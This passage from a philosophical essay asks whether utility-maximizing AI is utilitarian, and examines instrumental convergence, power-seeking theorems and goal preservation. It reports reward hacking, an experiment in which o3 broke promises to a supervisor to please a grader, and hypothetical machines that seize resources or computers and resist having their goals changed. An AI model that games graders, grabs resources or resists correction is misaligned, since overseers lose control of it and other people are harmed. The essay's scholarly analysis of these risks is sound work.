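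Roff adds that in both cases the good lies outside the agent. She writes that utilitarianism is "not a doctrine of egoism" because utilitarians believe in a good that exists independently of the agent and that the agent ought to serve. The learner's goal is also external, since the designer sets the reward and the learner can't change it.

Roff expects people to object that "utility" in a utility function differs from utility in moral philosophy. She replies that economists took the idea from Bentham. They first treated preferences as what contributes to a person's happiness, and then came to call the satisfaction of preferences "utility". The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of choice on this idea, and AI researchers rely on later work that built on theirs. She concludes that the concept means the same thing in both, and that people who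 adopt the mathematics commit themselves to the morality without saying so.

### Whose reward is it?

Reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust the learner, and nothing in the mathematics requires it to feel like anything. Researchers who model people as reinforcement learners haven't settled what, if anything, reward corresponds to in people. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx points out that whatever serves as reward in people has to be simple enough to be an innate signal but also has to be something people ultimately try to achieve, and these requirements are in tension.

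Even if reward were pleasure, the learner would be maximizing only its own. It would add up what one system receives over time, while a utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare. A person who pursued only their own pleasure over a lifetime would be an egoistic hedonist. Bentham would agree with such a person that pleasure makes a life go well, but he thought everyone's pleasure counts.

Roff's own examples fit the egoist better than the utilitarian. To show that act utilitarians can each act rightly and together cause chaos, she imagines cutting into a queue because she feels her time is worth more and would enjoy the shorter wait. An egoist would count only the time she saves, but a utilitarian also has to count the effects on the other people in the queue. Suppose each customer takes two minutes to serve and you push past five of them. You save ten minutes and each of the five loses two, so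 the total waiting time is unchanged. The annoyance you cause then counts against cutting in, unless you are in much more of a hurry than they are.

Something similar happens when she discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any pleasant experiences they like. Roff says that a rational utility maximizer would plug in and give up everything else. She compares this to wireheading, in which a learner tampers with its own inputs to get reward without doing its task. An egoistic hedonist would plug in, but a hedonistic utilitarian with children to feed, or with money that could relieve a famine, would probably have to stay out, because other people's suffering would outweigh one person's bliss.

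Roff partly sees the difficulty. She writes that the learner has no moral sentiments and is not naturally social, while a utilitarian has to learn to weigh her own projects against many other people's interests. She says the two "diverge slightly" here. But utilitarianism differs from the advice to pursue your own pleasure because it counts everyone equally, so a learner that doesn't do this lacks most of what made the theory controversial.

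An engineer could make the reward equal to the total welfare of everyone the system affects. A machine that learned to pursue that reward would behave like a utilitarian as long as the score tracked people's welfare. The engineer could instead reward tax revenue or games of chess won, using the same training algorithm. Roff herself says that the design of the reward function determines which values a learner serves. Any utilitarianism in the machine would therefore come from that design, not from the use of reinforcement learning.

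Her comparison between maximizing and acting rightly also conflicts with her later argument, which follows Hume, that a learner's policy carries no moral weight and that working out an objective doesn't mean the learner ought to act on it. The later argument is correct. A utilitarian says that we ought to do whatever maximizes welfare, while the learner only tends to do what earned reward in the past.

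### One formula, many utilities

Omohundro's chess robot chooses by expected utility, so one can ask the same question about it. Let a be an action and o a possible outcome. Then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ means the sum over all possible outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to the walker in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10, or 4, so the walker takes it. Another walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but assigns 4 to carrying the umbrella, 2 to getting wet and 8 to staying dry with free hands. For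 this walker, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it only 4. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, but the formula doesn't determine what they measure.

To get utilitarianism, one has to fix U. Let wᵢ(o) be the welfare of person i in outcome o. The utilitarian's function is

U(o) = w₁(o) + w₂(o) + … + wₙ(o)

A utilitarian agent, a paperclip maximizer and a perfectly spiteful machine would all maximize expected utility, but with different utility functions. The utilitarian agent's function is the sum of everyone's welfare, with each person counted once and given the same weight. The paperclip maximizer's function is the number of paperclips. The spiteful machine could use the negative of the welfare sum, and so work to make everyone as miserable as possible.

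The spiteful machine is a problem for Roff's historical reply. She is right that "utility" and "utilitarian" share an origin, but the concepts are different, because a machine that wants everyone to suffer can maximize utility without being a utilitarian.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason to use the formula. They considered an agent with preferences between gambles as well as between certain outcomes. They proved that if these preferences satisfy a few conditions, one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

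In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list four conditions of this kind. Completeness means that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two gambles doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

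A chess robot that prefers wins to draws and draws to losses can illustrate the construction. We assign a win utility 1 and a loss utility 0, then offer the robot either a certain draw or a gamble between winning and losing, varying the odds until it is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble gives a 60 per cent chance of winning, a draw has utility 0.6. Suppose a position is equally likely to lead to a draw or a win. Since a draw is as good to the robot as a 60 per cent chance of winning, the position is as good as an 80 per cent chance (half of 0.6 plus half of 1), which is also its expected utility. The averaging in the formula therefore comes from the ordinary rules of probability, and the construction has not yet used any moral principle.

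The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves open what the agent prefers, since a machine can have orderly preferences about anything. It also gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's, which a utilitarian needs to do. If we multiplied all the robot's utilities by 100 and added 20, a win, a draw and a loss would score 120, 80 and 20, and the robot would make the same choices. So we can't tell from the number 80 whether the robot gains more from a draw than Ben gains from his lunch.

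They also didn't prove that the agent contains a utility function or calculates with one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same preferences also fit an agent that has incoherent beliefs and doesn't maximize expected utility. Some philosophers also doubt that reason requires the conditions. The Encyclopedia describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and receives $10,000 for each step up. Nobody can feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step looks worth taking, but the last setting is agony that no money would make up for. The self-torturer's preferences violate transitivity, but each of them seems reasonable. This makes it less certain that every intelligent machine would become an expected utility maximizer, but it doesn't make such a machine any more or less utilitarian.

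### Harsanyi's bridge

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a mathematical argument that leads from expected utility to something like utilitarianism. Earlier utilitarians had assumed that one should add up people's welfare, but Harsanyi derived this from other premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider his paper a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century.

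He assumed that what is good for each individual satisfies the conditions for expected utility, and that what is good overall satisfies them too. He connected the two with a principle named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Harsanyi proved from these premises that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

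V(o) = a₁u₁(o) + a₂u₂(o) + … + aₙuₙ(o)

Each u here is one person's utility function, constructed as it was for the chess robot, and each a is a positive weight.

An example with two people shows where the addition comes from. Suppose Ann could have a holiday and Ben a bicycle, and that going without is worth 0 to each of them and 0 overall. One gamble gives both of them their presents if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Another gives Ann her holiday on heads and Ben his bicycle on tails. Either way, Ann has a one-half chance of her holiday and Ben has a one-half chance of his bicycle. The gambles are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Half the value of both presents together must then equal half the value of the holiday alone plus half the value of the bicycle alone, so the value of the two presents together is the sum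 of their separate values.

Someone who values equality for its own sake can reject this step. The first gamble always leaves Ann and Ben in the same position, while the second always gives one of them a present and the other nothing. An egalitarian may think the first gamble is better even though neither Ann nor Ben has any reason to prefer it, but would then have to give up the Pareto principle for gambles. The result also depends on everyone sharing the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from known risks to uncertainty, where people may judge the chances differently.

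The weighted sum is not yet utilitarianism, because Ann's weight could be ten times Ben's. To make the weights equal, we have to assume that we can compare different people's welfare and that it makes no moral difference who has which level of it. Harsanyi also argued from impartiality. He imagined a rational observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society, and argued that this observer would rank outcomes by the average of everyone's utilities. For a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as the total.

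Amartya Sen objected that the theorem, even with equal weights, concerns the wrong quantity. It applies to utilities that describe how gambles rank for a person, while utilitarians want to add up welfare, and Harsanyi hadn't shown that these are the same. The economist John Weymark later made the objection precise. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he describes its basis: the von Neumann-Morgenstern theory yields only a ranking of what is better and worse for someone, but Harsanyi's conclusion requires a scale on which the distances are meaningful.

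The gap between utility and welfare can change which outcome ranks higher. In a case from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Ann and Ben either have five units of welfare each or have ten and zero. The total is ten in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But if each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, the equal division scores about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but the sum now favours helping the worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and many of its supporters hold it because they reject utilitarianism. To close the gap, one would have to show that a sure amount of welfare is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of twice as much or nothing, though few people would take that bet with their whole lives.

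In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen's complaint. She argues that words like "well-being" never had a precise enough meaning for the complaint to apply. Similarly, someone who says that one box is twice the size of another could mean twice as wide or twice the volume, and until they choose, the claim is neither true nor false. Earlier utilitarians had not chosen a scale for welfare, so Harsanyi could reasonably propose one based on gambles. Greaves accepts, however, that his theorem gives at most a weighted utilitarianism.

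Harsanyi's theorem gives some support to the idea that expected utility and utilitarianism are related. Someone who thinks morality should obey the expected utility conditions, and who accepts the Pareto principle, will find it hard to avoid adding up people's utilities in some form. But the theorem concerns how to judge what is good overall, and a paperclip maximizer doesn't accept the Pareto principle. If it could make one more paperclip by letting everyone on Earth die, it would do so, even though the alternative is better for everyone. Its preferences satisfy the expected utility conditions, but it accepts none of the premises that would connect those preferences to anyone's welfare.

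### Who would seize the resources?

A choice about whether to seize resources illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of reaching a goal worth 100. Seizing some resources that other people need would raise that chance to 0.9 but cause those people harm of 60.

A paperclip maximizer counts the goal in paperclips and gives the harm no weight. Leaving the resources alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 100, or 50, and seizing them has an expected value of 0.9 × 100, or 90, so it seizes them. An egoist whose own welfare would rise by 100 if the goal were achieved makes the same comparison and also seizes them. For a utilitarian, the goal must be worth 100 in total welfare, and the harm counts in full. Seizing the resources is then worth 90 − 60, or 30, which is less than 50, so the utilitarian leaves them alone.

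The utilitarian's answer changes if the stakes rise. If the goal is worth 1,000 to total welfare, holding back has a value of 500 and seizing has a value of 900 − 60, or 840.

| Agent | Holds back | Seizes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer, goal worth 100 paperclips | 50 | 90 | Seizes |
| Egoist, goal worth 100 to itself | 50 | 90 | Seizes |
| Utilitarian, goal worth 100 in total welfare | 50 | 30 | Holds back |
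| Utilitarian, goal worth 1,000 in total welfare | 500 | 840 | Seizes |

In this example, the utilitarian seizes the resources only if the goal is worth more than 150, because the extra 0.4 probability of success then outweighs the harm of 60. The paperclip maximizer would seize them even if the harm were 60 million and the goal were worth a single paperclip, as long as doing so raised its chances of achieving the goal at all.

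The last row of the table supports people who, like Torres and Crary, fear what a utilitarian might do for the sake of a vast enough future. But agents with no interest in welfare seize resources more readily, so we can predict that a machine will seize them without assuming it is utilitarian. If anything, a utilitarian machine would have a reason to stop in some cases where the paperclip maximizer would go ahead.

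### Failures they share

Roff's argument is stronger when she compares how utility-maximizing machines and utilitarianism go wrong. AI researchers worry about side effects, which occur because an objective that covers only one part of the world gives everything else no weight. A chess robot will lock the laboratory door because its utility function doesn't include the people outside. Critics of utilitarianism have long made a similar complaint about rights. In Mill's account, society should protect a right only because doing so is useful, so a utilitarian has no other reason to respect it when violating it would be more useful.

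Her other main comparison concerns reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a common case in which a developer gives points for correct answers to hard problems and a few more for putting the answer in a box. The model can't yet solve the problems but can easily box its answers, so its format score climbs to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero. Roff observes that this is a "hack" only from the designer's point of view, since the model did what earned reward. She compares it to Bentham's remark that pushpin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. If pleasure is all that counts, people who enjoy pushpin more have no reason to choose poetry.

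Both comparisons are fair. But schools that teach to the test go wrong in the same way, and that doesn't make their head teachers utilitarians. The problem comes from optimizing hard for a measure that leaves out part of what people care about. Utilitarians face it if welfare is not all that matters, and so does anyone else who maximizes a single quantity.

A machine that really tried to maximize people's welfare would have further problems. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's work on comparing populations of different sizes. If the machine maximizes total welfare, it will prefer 200 million people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, to a million very happy people at 100 units each. Maximizing average welfare also has bad results. Suppose there are a thousand people at 100 units.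 Adding another thousand at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one person in torment at −1,000 lowers it only to about 99, so given the choice, the machine would add the tormented person. Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions of this kind.

Eckersley argues that systems which make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as those that allocate doctors' time, shouldn't use a fixed objective function. Learning the objective from human feedback would not avoid Arrhenius's result, because the feedback would contain the same conflicts. Eckersley would prefer a system that can treat some outcomes as impossible to rank and, for instance, ask a person what to do. This is a good argument against building a utilitarian machine, but it gives no reason to think that paperclip maximizers are utilitarian. They would never face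 the problem, because they have no need to compare populations.

Roff's proposals include constraints on what a machine may do, which Omohundro also wanted, and some way for it to register that it has had enough reward. Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips illustrates that "enough" can be hard to specify.

### Do trained models pursue reward?

Roff assumes that a reinforcement learner seeks reward, but this doesn't follow from its training. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that such agents do not, in general, optimize reward. In the common family of methods he discusses, a program uses the reward to adjust the network after it acts, strengthening whatever tendencies led to a good score. The trained network may pursue something else that happened to go along with reward. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded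 an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test the question in language models. The researchers, from OpenAI and from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model sought the leadership's approval, the second copy would break the promise more often. If it sought the grader's approval, the first copy would.

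The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also made it follow the grader more, and the average shift in its behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

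Højmark and colleagues tested mostly coding tasks, and stress that a model may think about graders in one setting but not another. Their method also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. But they also cite evidence from newer models. Anthropic found internal signs of attention to a grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

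So Turner was right that training on reward doesn't have to produce a model that seeks reward, but it sometimes does, and in o3 the tendency grew during training. That still doesn't make o3 the utilitarian Roff describes. A broken promise would have harmed the supervisor just as much in both versions of the test. The versions differed only in what the model believed the grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred.

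## Does the argument rest on a consequentialist view of reasons?

Even if the chess robot isn't a utilitarian, the argument about it may depend on a consequentialist view of reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom seem to assume that an agent with a goal has reason to do whatever would achieve it as fully as possible. Most of us don't treat our own goals this way. A man who wants a tidy garden doesn't think he should buy the whole street to keep his neighbours' leaves from blowing in. If goals don't give reasons in the way the argument requires, the robot may have no reason to lock the laboratory door.

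The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), examines this assumption in detail. He restates Bostrom's argument roughly as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal that a superintelligent agent might have.
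3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of resources.

Sharadin calls the opening premise promotionalism about instrumental reasons. For example, I have a reason to open my umbrella if I want to stay dry and the umbrella works, but not if it is full of holes or I want to get wet. Sharadin says that almost every philosopher accepts this much. He accepts it too, but rejects the premise about resources.

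Promotionalism of this kind is far from consequentialism, which is a view about which acts are right. Promotionalism implies only that you have some reason to open the umbrella if you want to stay dry. A Kantian can agree that a swindler has an instrumental reason to lie and still hold that he must not. Some philosophers hold that moral reasons also depend on what an act promotes, but Bostrom doesn't need that claim to predict what a machine will do.

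### Kant and Rawls argued this way too

Long before Bostrom, philosophers were working out what agents have reason to do regardless of their goals. Sharadin gives several examples, including Kant's argument for a duty of beneficence. On a common reading of that argument, people of limited strength and intelligence will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so each of them has reason to want a world in which people help one another.

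The political philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it or what they wanted from life. He thought they would still want "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, because these are useful for almost any plan of life. Christine Korsgaard, who works in Kant's tradition, argues that all rational agents have reason to value their own capacity to set goals, and tries to derive a commitment to morality from this. Mark Schroeder thinks that all our reasons for action come from our desires, which makes it hard to see how everyone could have the same moral reasons. He suggests that some actions might promote anyone's desires, whatever they are.

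Kant and Rawls both use this form of reasoning, so it can't by itself be a mark of utilitarian ethics. They are among the best-known opponents of utilitarianism, and Rawls offered his principles as an alternative to it. Rawls uses the reasoning partly because he wants principles for people who disagree about what is good, whereas a utilitarian already has an answer to that question.

Sharadin notes that the earlier arguments lead to conclusions most people welcome, such as helping and cooperating with others, while Bostrom's does not. Much of the difference comes from the agents' circumstances. Kant's argument relies on the fact that people can't manage alone. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would lose that reason to help others once it no longer needed their help.

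### When does an action promote a goal?

Sharadin thinks the premise about resources sounds obvious only because nobody has said exactly what "promotes" means. On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about than it would be on some baseline. In symbols, doing φ promotes goal G if

pr(G | the agent does φ) > B

The baseline B is hard to choose. In one of Sharadin's examples, a job applicant called Artie will get a post at Princeton only if he does nothing at all. If B is doing nothing, then doing nothing doesn't promote Artie's goal, even though it guarantees he'll achieve it, because it can't be more likely to succeed than itself.

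Using the probability just before the action doesn't work either. Artie, now in the job, has an 88 per cent chance of publishing regularly, which would give him a 95 per cent chance of tenure; a 10 per cent chance of publishing sporadically, which would give him a 75 per cent chance; and a 2 per cent chance of never publishing, which would give him a 0.1 per cent chance. His overall chance of tenure is therefore about 91 per cent. If he decides to publish sporadically, it falls to 75 per cent, so the account implies that publishing sporadically works against getting tenure. This is absurd, since publishing sporadically gives him a far better chance than never publishing.

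Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Instrumental reasons must then be comparative too, which affects how frightening they are. Whatever a man called Brett wants from life, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison. He therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but nobody needs to avoid him unless he is about to face that choice.

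Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument goes wrong in the same way. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none does promote almost any goal, but a machine will rarely face that choice, and we could make it rarer still by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. It would be more worrying if almost every agent had reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but Sharadin says this is false. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, a million dollars won't make him any more likely to get it than one dollar. If he wants to be middle class, extreme wealth would defeat his goal.

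The other main account of promotion, based on fit, holds that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world where it has counted 99 per cent of them fits its goal better than one where it has counted half, so each grain counted promotes the goal. But owning more resources doesn't by itself bring the world closer to one where the agent has finished counting. Sharadin concludes that on this account, too, acquiring resources promotes a goal only if the goal involves having them.

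### What Bostrom could reply

The fit account, taken alone, excludes too many instrumental reasons. If you want a cake, you have an instrumental reason to buy flour, even though having flour doesn't give you any more cake. You have that reason because buying flour makes a cake more likely later. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the fit account usually combine it with probability in such cases, so the dispute returns to the comparison between extreme and moderate resources.

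Bostrom can accept that reasons are comparative, because an agent that maximizes expected utility already compares all its options. His examples also mostly involve what Sharadin calls open-ended goals, which an agent can always pursue further. Sharadin replies that having more resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not spend his life trying to get them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones, and failure can be more devastating.

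Whether this reply works depends on the size of the gains and risks. To use invented numbers, suppose the pi machine can calculate a trillion digits for certain with the computers it has. If it tries to seize the world's computers, it has a one in ten chance of calculating a thousand trillion, and otherwise someone destroys it before it calculates any. The attempt has an expected value of a hundred trillion digits, so a machine that wants as many digits as possible will try, even though it will probably fail. A basic income wouldn't stop the machine, which would take the income and still want more.

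Sharadin also replies that Bostrom never shows that most possible goals are open-ended. He is right, and this weakens the claim that a superintelligent agent would be dangerous "almost whatever" it wanted. But people who build machines don't choose at random from all possible goals. They want machines that make money, cure diseases or do research, and there is no obvious point at which anyone has enough money, cures or knowledge. Bostrom could give up the claim about almost all goals and still have an argument about many of the goals developers would like to give a machine.

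### Promoting a goal and maximizing it

An agent can have a reason to promote a goal without having a reason to maximize it. Wanting to stay dry gives me a reason to carry an umbrella and, if promotion is all that matters, perhaps some reason to move to the desert. Promotionalism doesn't imply that the reason to move is strong, and my job and friends easily outweigh it. Sharadin suspects that even if machines have dangerous instrumental reasons, those reasons are very weak.

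But a weak reason is enough if nothing opposes it. The chess robot doesn't need a strong reason to lock the door, because its utility function contains only wins. The danger in the example comes from giving an agent a single goal and having it choose whichever action serves that goal best. These are assumptions about the robot's design, and they don't imply that people, or rational agents in general, ought to treat their goals this way.

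Designers could try to avoid the problem by capping the goal. If the pi machine's goal is exactly a trillion digits, its existing computers are certain to be enough, while the seizure has only a one in ten chance of success, so it does not attempt the seizure. But certainty is rare. If the modest plan has a 99 per cent chance of producing the trillion digits, and a more capable machine could raise that to 99.9 per cent by taking over, the capped machine will take over for the extra 0.9 percentage points. Bostrom's machine keeps checking its 32 paperclips for the same reason. Designers could instead tell the machine to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. It would then have no reason to prefer the takeover, but no reason to avoid it either, because both plans meet that threshold.

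Rules can do more than caps. A machine that has really adopted the rule "I never break into other computers" won't do so even to win a thousand more games. The wording matters because "let there be as few break-ins as possible" describes an outcome, and a machine with that goal might break into every computer on Earth once to lock everybody else out.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) considers agents with preferences about their own conduct, including an aversion to seeking power. He grants that if such agents are possible, we can't be certain that an agent with unknown preferences will take power when power would be useful. But if we know nothing about its preferences, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so the agent might still be more likely on balance to take it.

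Developers, by contrast, can try to train an aversion to power into a machine. If they succeed, Omohundro's prediction fails for that machine, as he allowed when he said that a drive operates unless something explicitly contradicts it. So the charge that the argument is consequentialist is partly true. The argument applies best to machines that choose entirely by results, and less well the more a machine also follows rules about what it may do.

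### Do the goals justify the means?

Jan Broersen of Utrecht University put the complaint more bluntly in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 post on the blog of the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project. He wrote that for Omohundro's systems the goals "will always justify the means". But justifying something usually means showing that it is acceptable, and Omohundro is only predicting what the robot would do. Similarly, saying "He will do anything for money" describes a man without approving of him.

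Broersen's main objection is instead that a program's goal has meaning only inside the space of possibilities that its designers gave it to search. A chess program searches positions on a board, so more computing power will make it better at finding moves but will never lead it to torture a grandmaster. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people, Broersen says, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent. In his view, anyone who gives a chess program actions outside chess has assumed the danger from the start.

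This is a good objection to Omohundro's more careless remarks about chess programs, and an ordinary chess engine is harmless. But developers now build systems that can do much more. Tarsney describes agents that take an objective stated in ordinary language, use a language model to plan how to achieve it, and then carry out the plan automatically, revising it as results come in. If such an agent can run programs and spend money, its designers have not limited it to moves on a board. Broersen comes close to conceding Omohundro's point with the drone example, since the drone kills its opponent without anyone telling it to.

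### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Several philosophers attack the argument without accusing anyone of utilitarianism or consequentialism. They often question the step from the claim that resources would be useful to a machine to the claim that it will pursue them. Bostrom treats the second claim as following from the first. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

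David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that agents usually have more than one goal. He has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. To show that machines will probably cause a catastrophe, one would have to show that they will want power enough to take it from humanity permanently. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and thinks it needs a much stronger argument than the claim that machines will sometimes seek power does, since most people seek some power but hardly any try to rule the world.

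Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we pick at random. For each possible outcome, we draw a random number for how much Sia wants it. Each number has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and is independent of the others. In any one-off choice between two actions, such as seizing a power station or dancing the Macarena, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other.

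When Gallow considers three or more options and also assumes that the numbers follow the same bell curve, he finds a slight bias towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action has many possible results, the good and bad ones average out, so its expected utility tends to be middling. A predictable action is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In his illustration, Sia's chances of choosing the three actions are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance.

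A series of choices produces a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of four later prizes. If each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a one in five chance that she wants today's prize most, so she will probably wait. Gallow shows that this bias need not support Bostrom, because an agent can keep its options open without protecting its life. In one of his games, the safe option leaves Sia with no further choices, while surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, so her bias makes her more likely to play.

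Gallow also finds some support for the claim that agents will preserve their desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get one particular prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping her desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep them two times out of three. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

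Gallow's result depends heavily on how he picks the desires. He sets the value Sia places on each world independently of the others, so learning that she loves a world with a million paperclips tells us nothing about how she feels about a world with a million and one. The desires of a paperclip maximizer, or of anything that wants more money or knowledge, follow a simple pattern that randomly picked desires hardly ever have. Gallow has shown that convergence is weak among arbitrary desires, but he hasn't shown this for the goals that people are likely to build or train into machines. He grants that a machine trained for a task may well want to do that task, and says that we need empirical work to find out what future systems will want.

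### Would a machine keep its goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rational agents must preserve their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

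A hypothetical machine wants to make paperclips and can press a button today to stop an engineer from erasing this goal overnight. If it doesn't press the button, it will make no paperclips tomorrow. But it will no longer have the goal tomorrow, so it won't be failing to pursue any goal it has then. Today it still has the goal, but nothing has gone wrong yet. Southan and colleagues call this the timing problem because there seems to be no time at which the machine is irrational.

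The obvious reply is that the machine makes its mistake today, when it decides not to press the button. Its goal is for there to be paperclips, it can predict that there will be fewer if it loses that goal, and pressing the button is a means of preventing that. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails.

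Even if they are right about what rationality requires, a machine might still press the button. An outcome-directed planner of the kind Omohundro describes ranks possible futures by its present goal, and the future with the engineer's change contains fewer paperclips. We can predict its choice from this without deciding whether a different choice would be irrational. The timing problem shows that this prediction depends on the machine's present goal covering what happens after that goal is gone. If the machine aimed only to satisfy whatever goal it had at each moment, it would have no reason to resist the engineer. The problem, as it stands, doesn't count against the predictions about survival and resources, because a machine that keeps its goal can still need both.

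### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace Omohundro's examples with mathematics. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain models it is usually better to keep options open than to close them. In a simplified case, a machine can shut down, or it can enter a room and settle in either of two places there. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 3, 2 and 1 among these three outcomes. Shutting down gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the places in the room gets it in the other four, so most of the distributions favour staying on.

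Thorstad's 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three problems for using such a theorem to predict catastrophe. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and a further argument is needed to show that this leads to disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that machines would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

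Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the room, so the same mathematics implies that most rewards favour going there. If that prediction is correct, we can easily make machines safe by offering them Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sensible machine would see that all of Dreamland is much like being off, then counting options is a poor way to predict what machines will do.

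His remaining objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, developers train machines on particular data for particular purposes rather than choosing the machines' values at random.

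This objection seems right, so Turner's theorem can't show by itself that trained machines are likely to seize power. But the objection doesn't show that training will go well, either. Thorstad is optimistic about that partly because language models understand morality. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act when a task rewards something else. In the grader experiment, o3 broke promises even though it could presumably have explained why they matter.

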